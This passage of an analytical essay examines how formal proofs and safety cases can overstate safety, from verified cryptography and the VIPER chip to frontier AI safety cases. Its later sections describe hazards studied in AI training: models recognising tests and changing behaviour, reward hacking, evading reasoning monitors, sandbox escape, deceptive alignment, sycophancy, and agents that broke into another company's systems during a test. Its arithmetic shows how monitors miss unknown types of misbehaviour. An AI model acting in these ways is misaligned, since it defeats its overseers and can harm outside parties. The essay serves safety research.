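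Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* a week after the first version of the paper, which described fewer bugs. He wrote that bugs in verified libraries keep turning up in the unverified components, and that so far nobody had found one in libcrux's verified code. As evidence, he cited HACL*, an older verified library that he helped build and that Firefox and Linux use. It contains about 135,000 lines of generated code and only 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, yet most of the bugs that users reported over nine years were in those 1,800 lines. The HACL* team also twice found mistakes in the specifications. Bhargavan said he had introduced one of the new libcrux bugs himself, in a fallback routine that his test machines never ran.

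He also wrote that Cryspen would be very interested to hear of a bug that verification should have caught. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes three, all concerning ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key that is designed to resist quantum computers. The simplest is a rounding mistake. ML-KEM stores some numbers in shortened form, using *d* bits, and later scales them back up. To recover a number from its short form *y*, the standard requires 3329 × *y* / 2^*d*, rounded to the nearest whole number. Programs usually round by adding half the divisor and then dropping the remainder:

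⌊(3329*y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋.

Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead, whatever the value of *d*. This is half of 3329, rounded down, and is right for the opposite operation, which divides by 3329. With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the correct result is ⌊1/2⌋ = 0, but the specification gives ⌊1664/2⌋ = 832.

Symbolic Software lists five values of *d* and claims that the specification is wrong for every input at each of them, but this is true for only four. When *d* is 11, the two formulas add 1664 and 1024, and the divisor is 2048. Their results differ for 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs and agree for the rest, including *y* = 0. The specification is still wrong, but the mistaken claim shows how easily people make such slips, even when they are looking for them.

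The second bug was also in the specification, where a line of the encryption formula added quantities in two incompatible representations without converting one of them first. The third was in a proof, which assumed that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, are always 0 or 1. Somebody had apparently copied the statement from a neighbouring proof about 1-bit numbers. In all three cases, the library's code was correct but a property was stated wrongly. The fourth bug in Kobeissi's count was also a wrongly stated property, an incorrect definition of multiplication in another part of the library. It is more serious than it may seem, because other proofs used the definition as an assumption.

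The verifier never ran on the affected proofs. It should otherwise have caught the mistakes, since correct code can't match a wrong specification. The build system accepts some files without checking them, including slow ones unless somebody changes a setting. Symbolic Software searched the code repository and found nothing that changes that setting. The project's table of verification results still listed the file with the false 12-bit statement as fully verified, although a comment at the top of that file gave a weaker status.

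Bhargavan had written that every change to the repository must pass verification again before it is merged. The two accounts are compatible if the automatic run skips the slow files, as it does by default. But a customer would not have read his statement that way, and the documentation put the boundary between verified and unverified code in the wrong place.

Bhargavan's claim that nobody had found a bug in verified code still holds after the three discoveries if "code" means the program that runs, because that program was correct each time. Calling a wrong formula in a specification a vulnerability is a stretch when no user was exposed to it. But customers pay for a verified library to know that the code meets the standard, and the proofs hadn't shown that for these parts. Symbolic Software also complains that his reply left out four of the six vulnerabilities known by then, including the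 repeated message numbers. It says Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and later merged them as Cryspen's own work. Bhargavan's post, which came before the three discoveries, doesn't discuss these events, but asks reviewers to work constructively with Cryspen.

Symbolic Software found the bugs without new proofs. Its staff compared the specification with the published standard line by line, and with neighbouring formulas that should have followed the same pattern. They then compared the documentation with the build files to see which proofs the verifier actually checked. Kobeissi presents his own lightweight audit method and a classification of five ways a verification boundary can fail.

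Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same five types of failure in both. The projects differed significantly in how they managed these failures: how systematically they documented the boundary between verified and trusted code, whether their automatic checks ran the proofs, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered. Even a careful team can't eliminate this boundary, because some code, such as the compiler, always has to be trusted. The team can choose only how much code to trust and how honestly to describe it.

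None of the 13 vulnerabilities is an example of a team choosing an easy property over an important one. The code was supposed to follow the published standard exactly, which is the right property for it. Cryspen's mistakes were in writing that property down, checking it, and describing how much of the code it covered.

### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

VIPER was a microprocessor designed in the 1980s by the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plants. Marketing material from 1988 claimed that it was the first microprocessor on sale with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". NASA asked a Texas company, Computational Logic, to examine the claim. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*,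 concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say the design had been proved correct.

The designers had described the chip at four levels, from top to bottom: what each instruction does, the steps within each instruction, the main functional blocks, and the circuit of logic gates. A complete proof would have linked each level to the next. Avra Cohn at Cambridge University, who did the main proofs, finished the one between the top two levels. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn explains that this proof establishes very little. Both levels used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, and the proof did not depend on what that unit did, so it would hold even for a chip that added wrongly. The work on the block level, which does describe the arithmetic, remained unfinished. For the step from blocks to gates, the designers relied on a form of exhaustive simulation, and later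 on a separate tool.

Cohn also reports errors in the top two descriptions, although none of them appeared in the manufactured chips. She herself swapped the names of two lines when she turned the designers' block diagram into formulas. She derived plausible results from the wrong description and discovered the swap much later by chance. These errors did no harm because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. For the same reason, even a perfect proof would have established less about the chips than buyers might think.

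The specification was also incomplete. One of VIPER's main safety features was that it was designed to stop when something went wrong, for example when the memory failed to respond in time. The top-level specification included a flag for whether the chip had stopped, but it left out some of the causes, including the memory time-out, and it didn't cover an operator resetting the chip. No proof against that specification could show that the chip times out or resets properly. According to Brock and Hunt, specifying the time-out would have required some notion of time, and the RSRE scientists didn't feel confident about going beyond their simple method, which described only how one instruction changes the chip's state. The specification of another processor of the period, the FM8502, did allow for arbitrary memory delays.

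This is the clearest example here of choosing a property because it can be checked. The designers knew about the time-out, considered it important enough to build into the chip, and left it out of the specification because their method couldn't easily express it. The case involves no accident, and neither Cohn nor Brock and Hunt report a chip that failed to stop.

The project's leader, John Kershaw, largely accepted the criticism. In a foreword to the NASA report, he conceded that the proof was incomplete in several areas concerning arithmetic, and that strictly nobody can prove anything about a physical device. He remained confident in the design because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips. That evidence may well have been good, but the advertisement had promised a proof. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw the controversy as a fundamental disagreement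 about what "proof" means. To a logician, it means a complete chain of valid steps from stated assumptions, but a buyer planning to put the chip in an aircraft would probably have taken it to mean that the chip doesn't make mistakes.

Cohn advised stating the level at which a device had been verified, never calling it simply "verified". She also observed that a theorem's formula includes its assumptions, but people summarising the theorem for an advertisement can easily leave them out. The chips were already being made when her group began its first proof, and they were on the market before the block-level work started. The proof could not have influenced the design of those chips, and anyone who found a serious error would have had to tell customers that a product already advertised as proved was wrong.

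### What a collection of failures cannot show

Kobeissi and Fonseca et al. together list 29 faults. Of these, 23 were outside the verified boundary, five were properties stated wrongly, and one (two, counting Verdi's memory problem) was a property nobody had stated. This count may understate how common unstated properties are, because people who audit a verified system usually compare it with its specification or a published standard, and a missing property is hardest to notice when it appears in neither. Vanhoef found the Wi-Fi flaw because he happened to look again at a line of code that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the program ran it twice.

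These cases also can't be used to estimate how often verified systems fail, since they were chosen because something went wrong. Suppose that 10 out of 200 verified systems fail within ten years, and 600 out of 2,000 unverified ones. The failure rates would be 5 and 30 per cent. A list of verified systems that failed would contain only the ten, and would be the same if the other 190 had never existed. Journalists and researchers are also more likely to report a system's failure if it was advertised as proved correct.

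Verified and unverified systems are also hard to compare directly. Fonseca and colleagues read one year of bug reports, 555 in all, for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, compared with none in the verified prototypes. They warn against comparing the totals for the two groups, because the unverified systems have many more features and users, and their bugs came from users' reports, while the researchers searched the prototypes by hand. An earlier study that they cite tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a verified compiler. The other ten averaged more than 31 each, but these counts don't account for differences in the compilers' size and features.

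In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques. The comparison should test whether a team that spends its budget on proofs produces more reliable software than a team that spends the same budget on testing and review. Comparing the prototypes with the four unverified systems doesn't settle this, because nobody matched their budgets. Kobeissi's comparison with Amazon doesn't either, since both libraries contain verified code.

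## What the safety argument establishes after the substitution

A proof can be correct and still leave a system almost as dangerous as it was before. A short calculation shows how. Let *H* be the event that a hazard occurs over some period, such as a year of use, and let φ be the property that the engineers proved. The symbol ¬φ means that the property is false, and P(*H* | φ) is the probability of the hazard if the property is true. The hazard can occur in either case, so

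P(*H*) = P(*H* | φ) × P(φ) + P(*H* | ¬φ) × P(¬φ).

No probability exceeds 1, so replacing P(φ) and P(*H* | ¬φ) with 1 can only make the right-hand side larger. This gives an upper bound on the risk:

P(*H*) ≤ P(*H* | φ) + P(¬φ).

P(¬φ) is the doubt about the property, and P(*H* | φ) is the remaining risk. A finished system either has the property or lacks it, so the doubt measures how unsure a careful assessor should be after seeing the evidence. A proof reduces the doubt but does not change the remaining risk.

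Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remaining risk is 0.01 and that testing has reduced the doubt about whether the property φ holds to 0.001. The bound is their sum, 0.011. The team then proves φ, which cuts the doubt a thousandfold, to 0.000001. The bound falls only to 0.010001, about 9 per cent lower, and no proof of φ could take it below 0.01. Halving the remaining risk instead would have lowered the bound to 0.006.

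The bound is also generous to the proof. Rearranging the exact formula gives

P(*H*) − P(*H* | φ) = P(¬φ) × [P(*H* | ¬φ) − P(*H* | φ)].

The left-hand side is how much complete certainty about φ would reduce the estimated risk. In the example, this is about 0.0005 if the hazard follows in only half of the cases where the property fails. If the hazard is equally likely whether or not the property holds, the bracket is zero and the proof does not change the estimated risk. The bracket can also be negative. In the earlier hospital example, enforcing the schema let more wrong doses through, so certainty that every order follows it would raise the estimated risk.

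The formula concerns what an assessor should believe. A successful proof does not change the system, but a counterexample may lead engineers to fix a fault and make the system safer.

A team can make the doubt about φ look small by defining φ narrowly. If φ is a statement about the running system, the doubt includes bugs in the verifier, like the script that reported success when IronFleet's prover had crashed, and false assumptions about the hardware. If φ is only a theorem about a mathematical model, the doubt is close to zero, but any mismatch between the model and the machine then adds to the remaining risk.

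The remaining risk also contains the linking premises. If a safety argument needs four of them besides φ, then

P(*H* | φ) ≤ P(*H* | φ and all four premises) + the sum of the doubts about each premise.

If the team is 95 per cent sure of each of the four premises, those doubts add up to 0.2, which is 200 times the doubt about φ before the proof. A false premise doesn't always lead to harm, so the true risk may be much lower, but showing this requires working out what happens when each premise fails.

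Proofs help most when the doubt is larger than the remaining risk. If the remaining risk were 0.0000001 and the doubt 0.001, the same proof would lower the bound by a factor of about 900.

### How the wording changes

Safety cases consist mostly of prose and usually include none of this arithmetic. Suppose the hospital's assistant writes drug orders and messages to patients. The engineers want to argue that it doesn't harm patients, but they can't check most of what that involves, so they prove instead that no completed order exceeds the maximum dose for the drug it names. The table uses invented claims to show four ways the text of the argument might change.

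| What changes | Before the substitution | After the substitution |
|---|---|---|
| The top claim keeps its wide wording while the evidence narrows | "The assistant is safe for patients because it orders the drug and dose that the doctor intended." | "The assistant is safe for patients because no order exceeds the maximum dose." |
| Certainty about the proof becomes certainty about safety | "In tests, wrong doses were rare, but we cannot rule them out." | "We have mathematically verified the safety of dosing." |
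| Hazards without a checkable property drop off the list | "Hazards: overdose, underdose, wrong drug, harmful advice in a message." | "Hazard: overdose." |
| Effort and review time go to the proved part | "Two pharmacists spent a month comparing orders with doctors' notes." | "Two reviewers spent a month on the proof. Other assumptions rest on engineering judgement." |

Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease (2006) compiled *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* from general lists of fallacies and a survey of real safety arguments. It is meant to help engineers, who may have no training in logic, find mistakes like these. Several of its entries match the table fairly well.

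When the top claim keeps its wording, "safe" covers every way a patient could be harmed, but the reason after "because" covers only the maximum dose. This is the fallacy of composition, inferring that a whole has some quality because a part has it. The argument would be valid with the added premise that only doses above the maximum harm patients, but that premise is false, since the wrong drug can harm a patient at a normal dose.

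"Verified the safety of dosing" is closest to equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning partway through an argument. The engineers use "verified" to refer to the theorem about the maximum dose, but a hospital manager will probably think it covers the right dose as well. In the calculation above, the manager would be mistaking the doubt, 0.000001, for the total risk, which is 10,000 times as large. VIPER's buyers were in much the same position when they read that there was a proof for the chip.

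A safety case that leaves out hazards can greatly understate the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious overdose is 0.01, of an underdose 0.01, of a wrong drug 0.02 and of harmful advice 0.02. The chance that at least one of them occurs is at most 0.06. If the limit and its proof reduce the chance of an overdose to 0.0001, this upper bound falls by about a sixth, to 0.0501. A safety case that lists only overdoses reports 0.0001, about 1/500 of the figure it should have reported.

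Greenwell and colleagues would class this as an omission of key evidence. It is the hardest of the four to find with a list of fallacies, because most fallacies are faulty steps in an argument, and a missing hazard leaves no step to examine. The reviewer needs a list of hazards from another source to compare with the argument.

Misdirected effort makes the document less useful without making any sentence in it false. Suppose that every ten days of proof work cuts the doubt by 90%, while every ten days of hazard analysis, with the repairs it leads to, cuts the remaining risk by 10%. If the doubt starts at 0.001 and the remaining risk at 0.01, the first ten days lower the bound by 0.0009 if the team works on the proof and by 0.001 if it works on the analysis. A second ten days on the proof would lower the bound by 0.00009, and a second ten days on the analysis by 0.0009. The proof work would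 again cut the doubt by 90%, but it would lower the bound only a tenth as much as the analysis would.

The resulting document might have 60 pages on the proof and one page on everything else. Greenwell and colleagues list verbose argument among their diversionary fallacies, and 60 pages of sound mathematics can divert reviewers even if nobody intends it. Reviewers with a fixed number of days will spend most of them on the proof, where they are least likely to find anything that affects a patient.

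### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the STPA method, thinks safety cases by their nature encourage this kind of error. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to conclude that it is, so she would rather have them look for ways it is unsafe.

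This criticism applies to formal verification too, because people choose which property to verify, and confirmation bias can affect that choice. A team that wants to finish has a reason to prefer a property it expects to hold. The verifier's search for a counterexample is not affected by this bias, so the result looks more objective than the choice of property was.

Supporters of safety cases have had to face this problem since at least 2006, when a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. Feakins and colleagues take the idea of "paper safety" from this review. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", but the authorities, including the Ministry of Defence,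 considered and rejected the idea.

One reply to Leveson is that she describes badly written safety cases. Tim Kelly, who developed a widely used notation for safety arguments, complained in 2008 about safety cases that end up as "shelf-ware". On this view, engineers should begin the case before the design is fixed, when they have no finished product to defend, and keep revising it for as long as the system is in use. Another reply is to make doubt part of the method. In *Assurance 2.0*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask engineers to record "defeaters", reasons a claim or step might be wrong, and to answer each one in the case.

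Both replies concern how engineers ought to write safety cases, whereas Leveson's criticism concerns how people behave when they write them. Starting early helps with the list of hazards, but the people who draw it up still want the project to succeed. Defeaters help only with doubts that somebody thinks of. The criticism also applies beyond safety cases, since a team could go through a regulator's checklist, or even a hazard analysis, in the same spirit. Leveson's criticism is a reason to give someone the job of arguing that the system is unsafe.

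Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revived the dispute for AI in 2025 by arguing that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect such evidence throughout development, and that his complaint applies to the safety cases AI researchers have written so far.

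### Evaluations in place of proofs

Proofs play almost no part in the AI cases. Their evidence comes mostly from evaluations, in which researchers give a model a set of tasks and measure what it does. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large general-purpose networks, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software. Some researchers still propose to prove AI systems safe.

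An evaluation leaves much more doubt than a proof, but it can measure something closer to the hazard. For example, researchers can let a model attack a simulated company network, although nobody can write a formula for "helps a criminal break into a company". If the model fails in all 100 independent attempts, the researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about 3 per cent. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would pass this test more than a third of the time, and a criminal who ran it 300 times would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

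Evaluations also have a weakness that proofs don't share. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the claim that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A proof that covers every input holds whether or not the model recognises a test. An evaluation, by contrast, can leave considerable doubt even about the narrow property it measures, in addition to the remaining risk.

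The same substitution can happen with tests. A team may choose a test because it exists and gives a number, just as another team chooses local robustness because a verifier can check it. The likely distortions differ, however. Few readers would mistake a score of 94 per cent for certainty, but a score can easily lead a team to make too broad a claim or leave out a hazard it hasn't measured.

### Frontier safety cases and their critics

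"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why such a model is safe enough. They expected this to help both self-regulating companies and governments. The same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out types of argument that a developer could use. The UK's AI Security Institute then built on their work with templates, including one arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

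Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, of the University of York, criticised this work in March 2026. Their main complaint is that the argument starts too late. They write that an aerospace engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds at it are only one step among many. Clymer and colleagues explicitly focus on decisions about deployment. Later work, such as a 2025 paper by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues, mentions earlier stages but proposes a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that a developer can't judge such a stage separately from the rest.

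The cyber template makes the wide claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and supports it directly with narrow evidence, with no argument in between. Even if every test result is right, the case still has to explain why a model that fails those tests poses no risk, for instance when a skilled attacker uses it with better tools. Feakins and colleagues treat the missing argument as a fault in how the case is written, but it is also where the linking premises would have gone.

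Feakins and colleagues also question how the frontier safety cases define harm. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, when developers have given a model a slightly different goal from the one they intended, that becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions, or when people could foresee a certain number of deaths, and who decides. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could cause psychological harm without meeting the threshold. Restricting a safety case to catastrophes is reasonable, provided its top claim uses the word "catastrophe" and not "harm".

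Feakins and colleagues concede that the "threat models" in the literature, such as a model helping someone to build a weapon, resemble the hazardous events of safety engineering. The frontier cases therefore start from a short list of feared outcomes, not simply from whatever evidence is available, and end with the tests that researchers know how to run. They include little of the hazard analysis that would come in between and derive requirements for each stage of development.

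This is partly because the field is young. Anthropic describes its published examples as sketches of an argument's structure, and says a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages. The company thinks that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety is probably infeasible, but that a safety case should be a clear, checkable argument, ideally for a bound on the probability of catastrophe. That bound would have to include the remaining risk, and current evaluations provide the least support for estimates of that risk.

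As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument whose top goal is to show that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It begins with two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. The other is "CBRN capabilities", the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument links each event to controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each control.

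A further example shows how developers could handle weapons knowledge. The training data is too large for them to remove all the dangerous material, so they train the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, they also train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the risk that the human feedback has made the model more sycophantic. Someone reading the record can see which part of the danger each measure is meant to address.

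The sketch begins from hazards, as the critics recommend, but only partly. They define a hazardous event as one that can cause harm, and a capability isn't an event. Someone obtaining usable help with a weapon would be one. The sketch also takes its evidence from existing research on AI safety, and several of its elements are placeholders. It doesn't show that the evidence for each control is sufficient, which the critics leave to later work, so a developer could fill in the lower half with the same tests as before.

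### Claims cut to fit the evidence

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, set conditions for papers that claim a frontier model is safe enough, below a threshold of concern or adequately protected. They argue that in most of machine learning, more important claims require more disclosure, but that the reverse is often true of frontier safety claims, a pattern they call an "evidential inversion". For example, a developer may report that outside testers found its model gave no meaningful help with weapons, without publishing the tests or the reason for the threshold.

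A paper would list every such claim it makes and state which version of the model was tested, in what environment, with which other components switched on, and with what uncertainty. Researchers would release the test materials, or have a confidential panel examine them if publication would be dangerous. If neither is possible, the paper could still mention the result as context, but couldn't use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

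The proposal includes an invented submission that shows what a scope statement reveals. The headline claim is that a model stays below a set level of danger on 2,400 prompts about weapons. According to the scope statement, the researchers asked the model each question directly, without tools or examples. They didn't estimate how often the judges were wrong or check whether the model recognised the test. The headline claim could therefore be true even if the model is dangerous when someone gives it tools. The same submission, though written as an example of careful wording, states that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71 to 94 per cent, which is an increase.

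These rules address claims that are broader than their evidence. They also separate descriptive claims (the model refused 94 per cent of these prompts) from normative ones (the model is safe enough), which makes it harder to move from one to the other unnoticed. But the proposal starts from claims and evidence, so a hazard that no paper mentions never enters the list. It also covers only conference papers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues explicitly leave deployment decisions to others.

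A reproducible result can also be irrelevant, because another laboratory can rerun a test and get the same score even if the test measures the wrong thing. Vishwarupe and colleagues write about measured evaluations, but a formal proof would meet their disclosure criteria more easily than almost any evaluation, because anyone with the files can rerun the verifier. A proof that an output is valid JSON could meet all of those criteria, with only the scope statement to suggest that the proof has little to do with patients.

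### OpenAI's hazards

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how requiring risks to be measurable can change which hazards get priority. For the capabilities OpenAI tracks most closely, the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria, and OpenAI described them as areas with mature evaluations. It listed five others as "research categories" that could pose severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks.

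OpenAI didn't say which criterion each of the five failed, so measurability may not have been the reason in every case. It did say it was still developing threat models and evaluations for them. Requiring a measurement makes sense, because a company can't enforce a threshold it can't detect. OpenAI also kept the other hazards on a visible second list. But a hazard can be both severe and hard to measure, and the framework attached its binding commitments, such as safeguards before release, to capability levels in the tracked categories.

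During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The following month, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI was looking to change the framework, so the 2025 criteria may not last.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, starts from hazards much closer to that incident. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

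The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for dangers that arise from what a model might do during training. It might exploit a flaw in the scoring to earn rewards without doing the task properly, recognise that it is being tested, evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, or escape from its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of the agents' activity. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company.

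OpenAI organises the text by safeguard (alignment training, containment and monitoring), but the hazards clearly come first in the reasoning, because the safeguards were a response to misbehaviour that had recently occurred. Starting from hazards is better than starting from a catalogue of available tests. However, a list drawn largely from past incidents may leave out dangers that have not yet caused one. Some entries, like Thomas's hydraulic leak, are also causes rather than hazards. Exploiting a scoring flaw, for example, matters mainly because of what the model may do to exploit it.

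Most of the evidence for the safeguards comes from measurement. One requirement is that a monitor reliably catches known types of misbehaviour, and developers can test this because they have examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 99 per cent of misaligned actions of known types and 20 per cent of the others, and that one misaligned action in five is of an unknown type. The monitor then misses about 17 per cent of all misaligned actions, not 1 per cent. A safety case that quotes only the 99 per cent uses the detection rate for known types in place of the rate for all misaligned actions, which is the one the argument requires.

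Another requirement is more like the lift example. The training run must pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Engineers could state this as a formal property and perhaps prove it for the software that controls the run. The proof would cover what happens after an alert, but not whether the monitor raises one.

The guidelines also contain something like an answer to Leveson, because they give one person the task of arguing that the system is unsafe. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. But the dissenter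 works for the same company and begins with a case that somebody else has framed, so a hazard missing from the case may also be missing from the dissent.

By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It also said that the Hugging Face incident had shown why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. Outside organisations began to assess some of the claims. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, will examine:

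- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against its developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

The claims about evaluations and internal use are worded to match their evidence. They cover only what testers have managed to provoke and what has happened so far. The claims about incentives and detection go further, because they cover why a model behaves as it does and what monitors would catch in cases that haven't arisen. Apollo has said that its reports will include the questions it couldn't assess.

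None of the four claims is that a model won't subvert its developers. To infer that from the claim about evaluations, OpenAI would have to assume that a model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests, but OpenAI's own guidelines treat a model's ability to recognise tests as a danger. Even if all four claims hold up, a later summary reporting that "independent assessors found no risk of subversion" would broaden the claim in the same way the hospital's engineers did.

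## When a checkable property is the right one to claim

A narrow claim does no harm as long as everyone who relies on it knows how narrow it is. Apollo's claim about evaluations is useful because readers can compare it with what the testers tried. There are also good reasons to choose a property because a tool can check it, and some apply most strongly to the systems people understand least.

### Claims that a weaker assessor can check

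A broad claim informs readers only if somebody can assess it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 AI systems are dangerous, and that the assessors can't understand how the systems work, so they approve 90 per cent of the safe and dangerous ones alike. They approve 72 safe systems and 18 dangerous ones. One in five approved systems is dangerous, the same proportion as before the assessment, so approval is no evidence that a system is safe.

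Now suppose the developers prove only that their systems can't send data over a network. If half of the dangerous systems could have done harm only that way, the share of dangerous systems falls from 20 to 10 per cent. "Cannot use the network" is therefore a more useful claim than "approved as safe", even though it sounds weaker.

This advantage grows as systems become more capable than the people who assess them. Nobody can reliably judge the plans of a system that plans better than they do, but an engineer can still find out whether it has the password to the company's bank account. Checking a proof also takes far less skill than finding one. Anthropic's Claude wrote a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Nobody will read all 13 million lines, but a program checks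 every step. People need to read only the statement, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2, and the definitions it uses, and they don't need to trust or understand the author.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a similar use of proofs for AI. FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Without such a proof, an outside evaluator cannot confirm that a company serves its customers the model the evaluator tested. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

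Any argument from an evaluation to a product's behaviour needs the premise that both involve the same model. FlashProve could turn this premise into a theorem, which is a good use for a narrow property, although the proof doesn't show that the model's reply is true or harmless. The prototype still needs too much computing for routine use, about 72 times as much per graphics processor as ordinary serving. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the published paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match.

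This defence is weaker for more capable systems, which can find more ways round a narrow restriction. A system without a network connection may persuade an employee to copy a file for it. If only a tenth of the dangerous systems in the example needed the network, the proof would reduce their share from 20 to 18 per cent, not to 10. So a team can't assume that a property that controlled most of the danger in one system will do so in its successor. A narrow claim is also useful only while its limits are stated with it, and the advertisements for VIPER left out the limits of its proof.

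### Conditions that every safe system must meet

Some properties are worth proving because a system can't be safe without them. A single counterexample to such a property shows that the system is unsafe, so the team can stop arguing and repair it.

We learn less from a successful proof. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 designs are dangerous and that 12 of the dangerous ones lack φ. A verifier rejects those 12, so 18 of the remaining 88 designs are dangerous, or about 20 per cent. If all 30 dangerous designs had satisfied φ, every design would have passed and the share would still be 30 per cent.

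Memory safety comes close to being such a condition. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. A program that breaks this rule may overwrite its own data or let an attacker run other code, so we can't rely on any other theorem about its behaviour. Hospital software needs more than memory safety, since it can send the wrong drug without any memory error. But a memory error on an input that an outsider controls is reason enough to hold back a release.

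Before treating a counterexample as decisive, the team has to ask whether a safe system could break the property. Katz and colleagues first counted one behaviour of the ACAS Xu networks as a violation, then decided it was acceptable. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the violations were unavoidable and none was a near-collision. Neither property was necessary for safety, so those counterexamples showed only that the properties had been specified wrongly.

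### Stating a property before the tools can prove it

Another argument for formal properties is that the tools for proving them keep getting better. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) paired a general-purpose coding agent with automatic checks, such as one against proofs that silently drop the target statement. The agent proved every targeted statement in four collections of proofs. In one of them, earlier language-model provers had proved barely one statement in eight.

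People working by hand didn't improve at that rate. *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that contributors to a contest to verify the standard library of the Rust programming language wrote 725 proof set-ups for one tool in the first year. Growth in handwritten contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees, levelled off around October 2025, when only a small fraction of the library was covered. The contest then turned to set-ups that software generates.

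A team that has written its requirement as a formula benefits from every improvement in provers without further work, which is a reason to state the difficult property now, even if no tool can yet prove it. For example, the electricity-grid benchmark in the neural network contest moved from the second track in 2025 to the main track a year later. The prospect of better provers doesn't justify proving an easier property in the meantime and hoping that progress will eventually extend the result to the hazard, because a faster prover can't help with a requirement that nobody has written down.

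### Building the system around the property

So far, the team has taken the system as given and looked for a property to fit it. Engineers can also change the system until a checkable property nearly matches the hazard.

An interlock prevents an action unless some condition holds. The lift's door lock is one, and it works because the designers made the car's movement depend on the doors.

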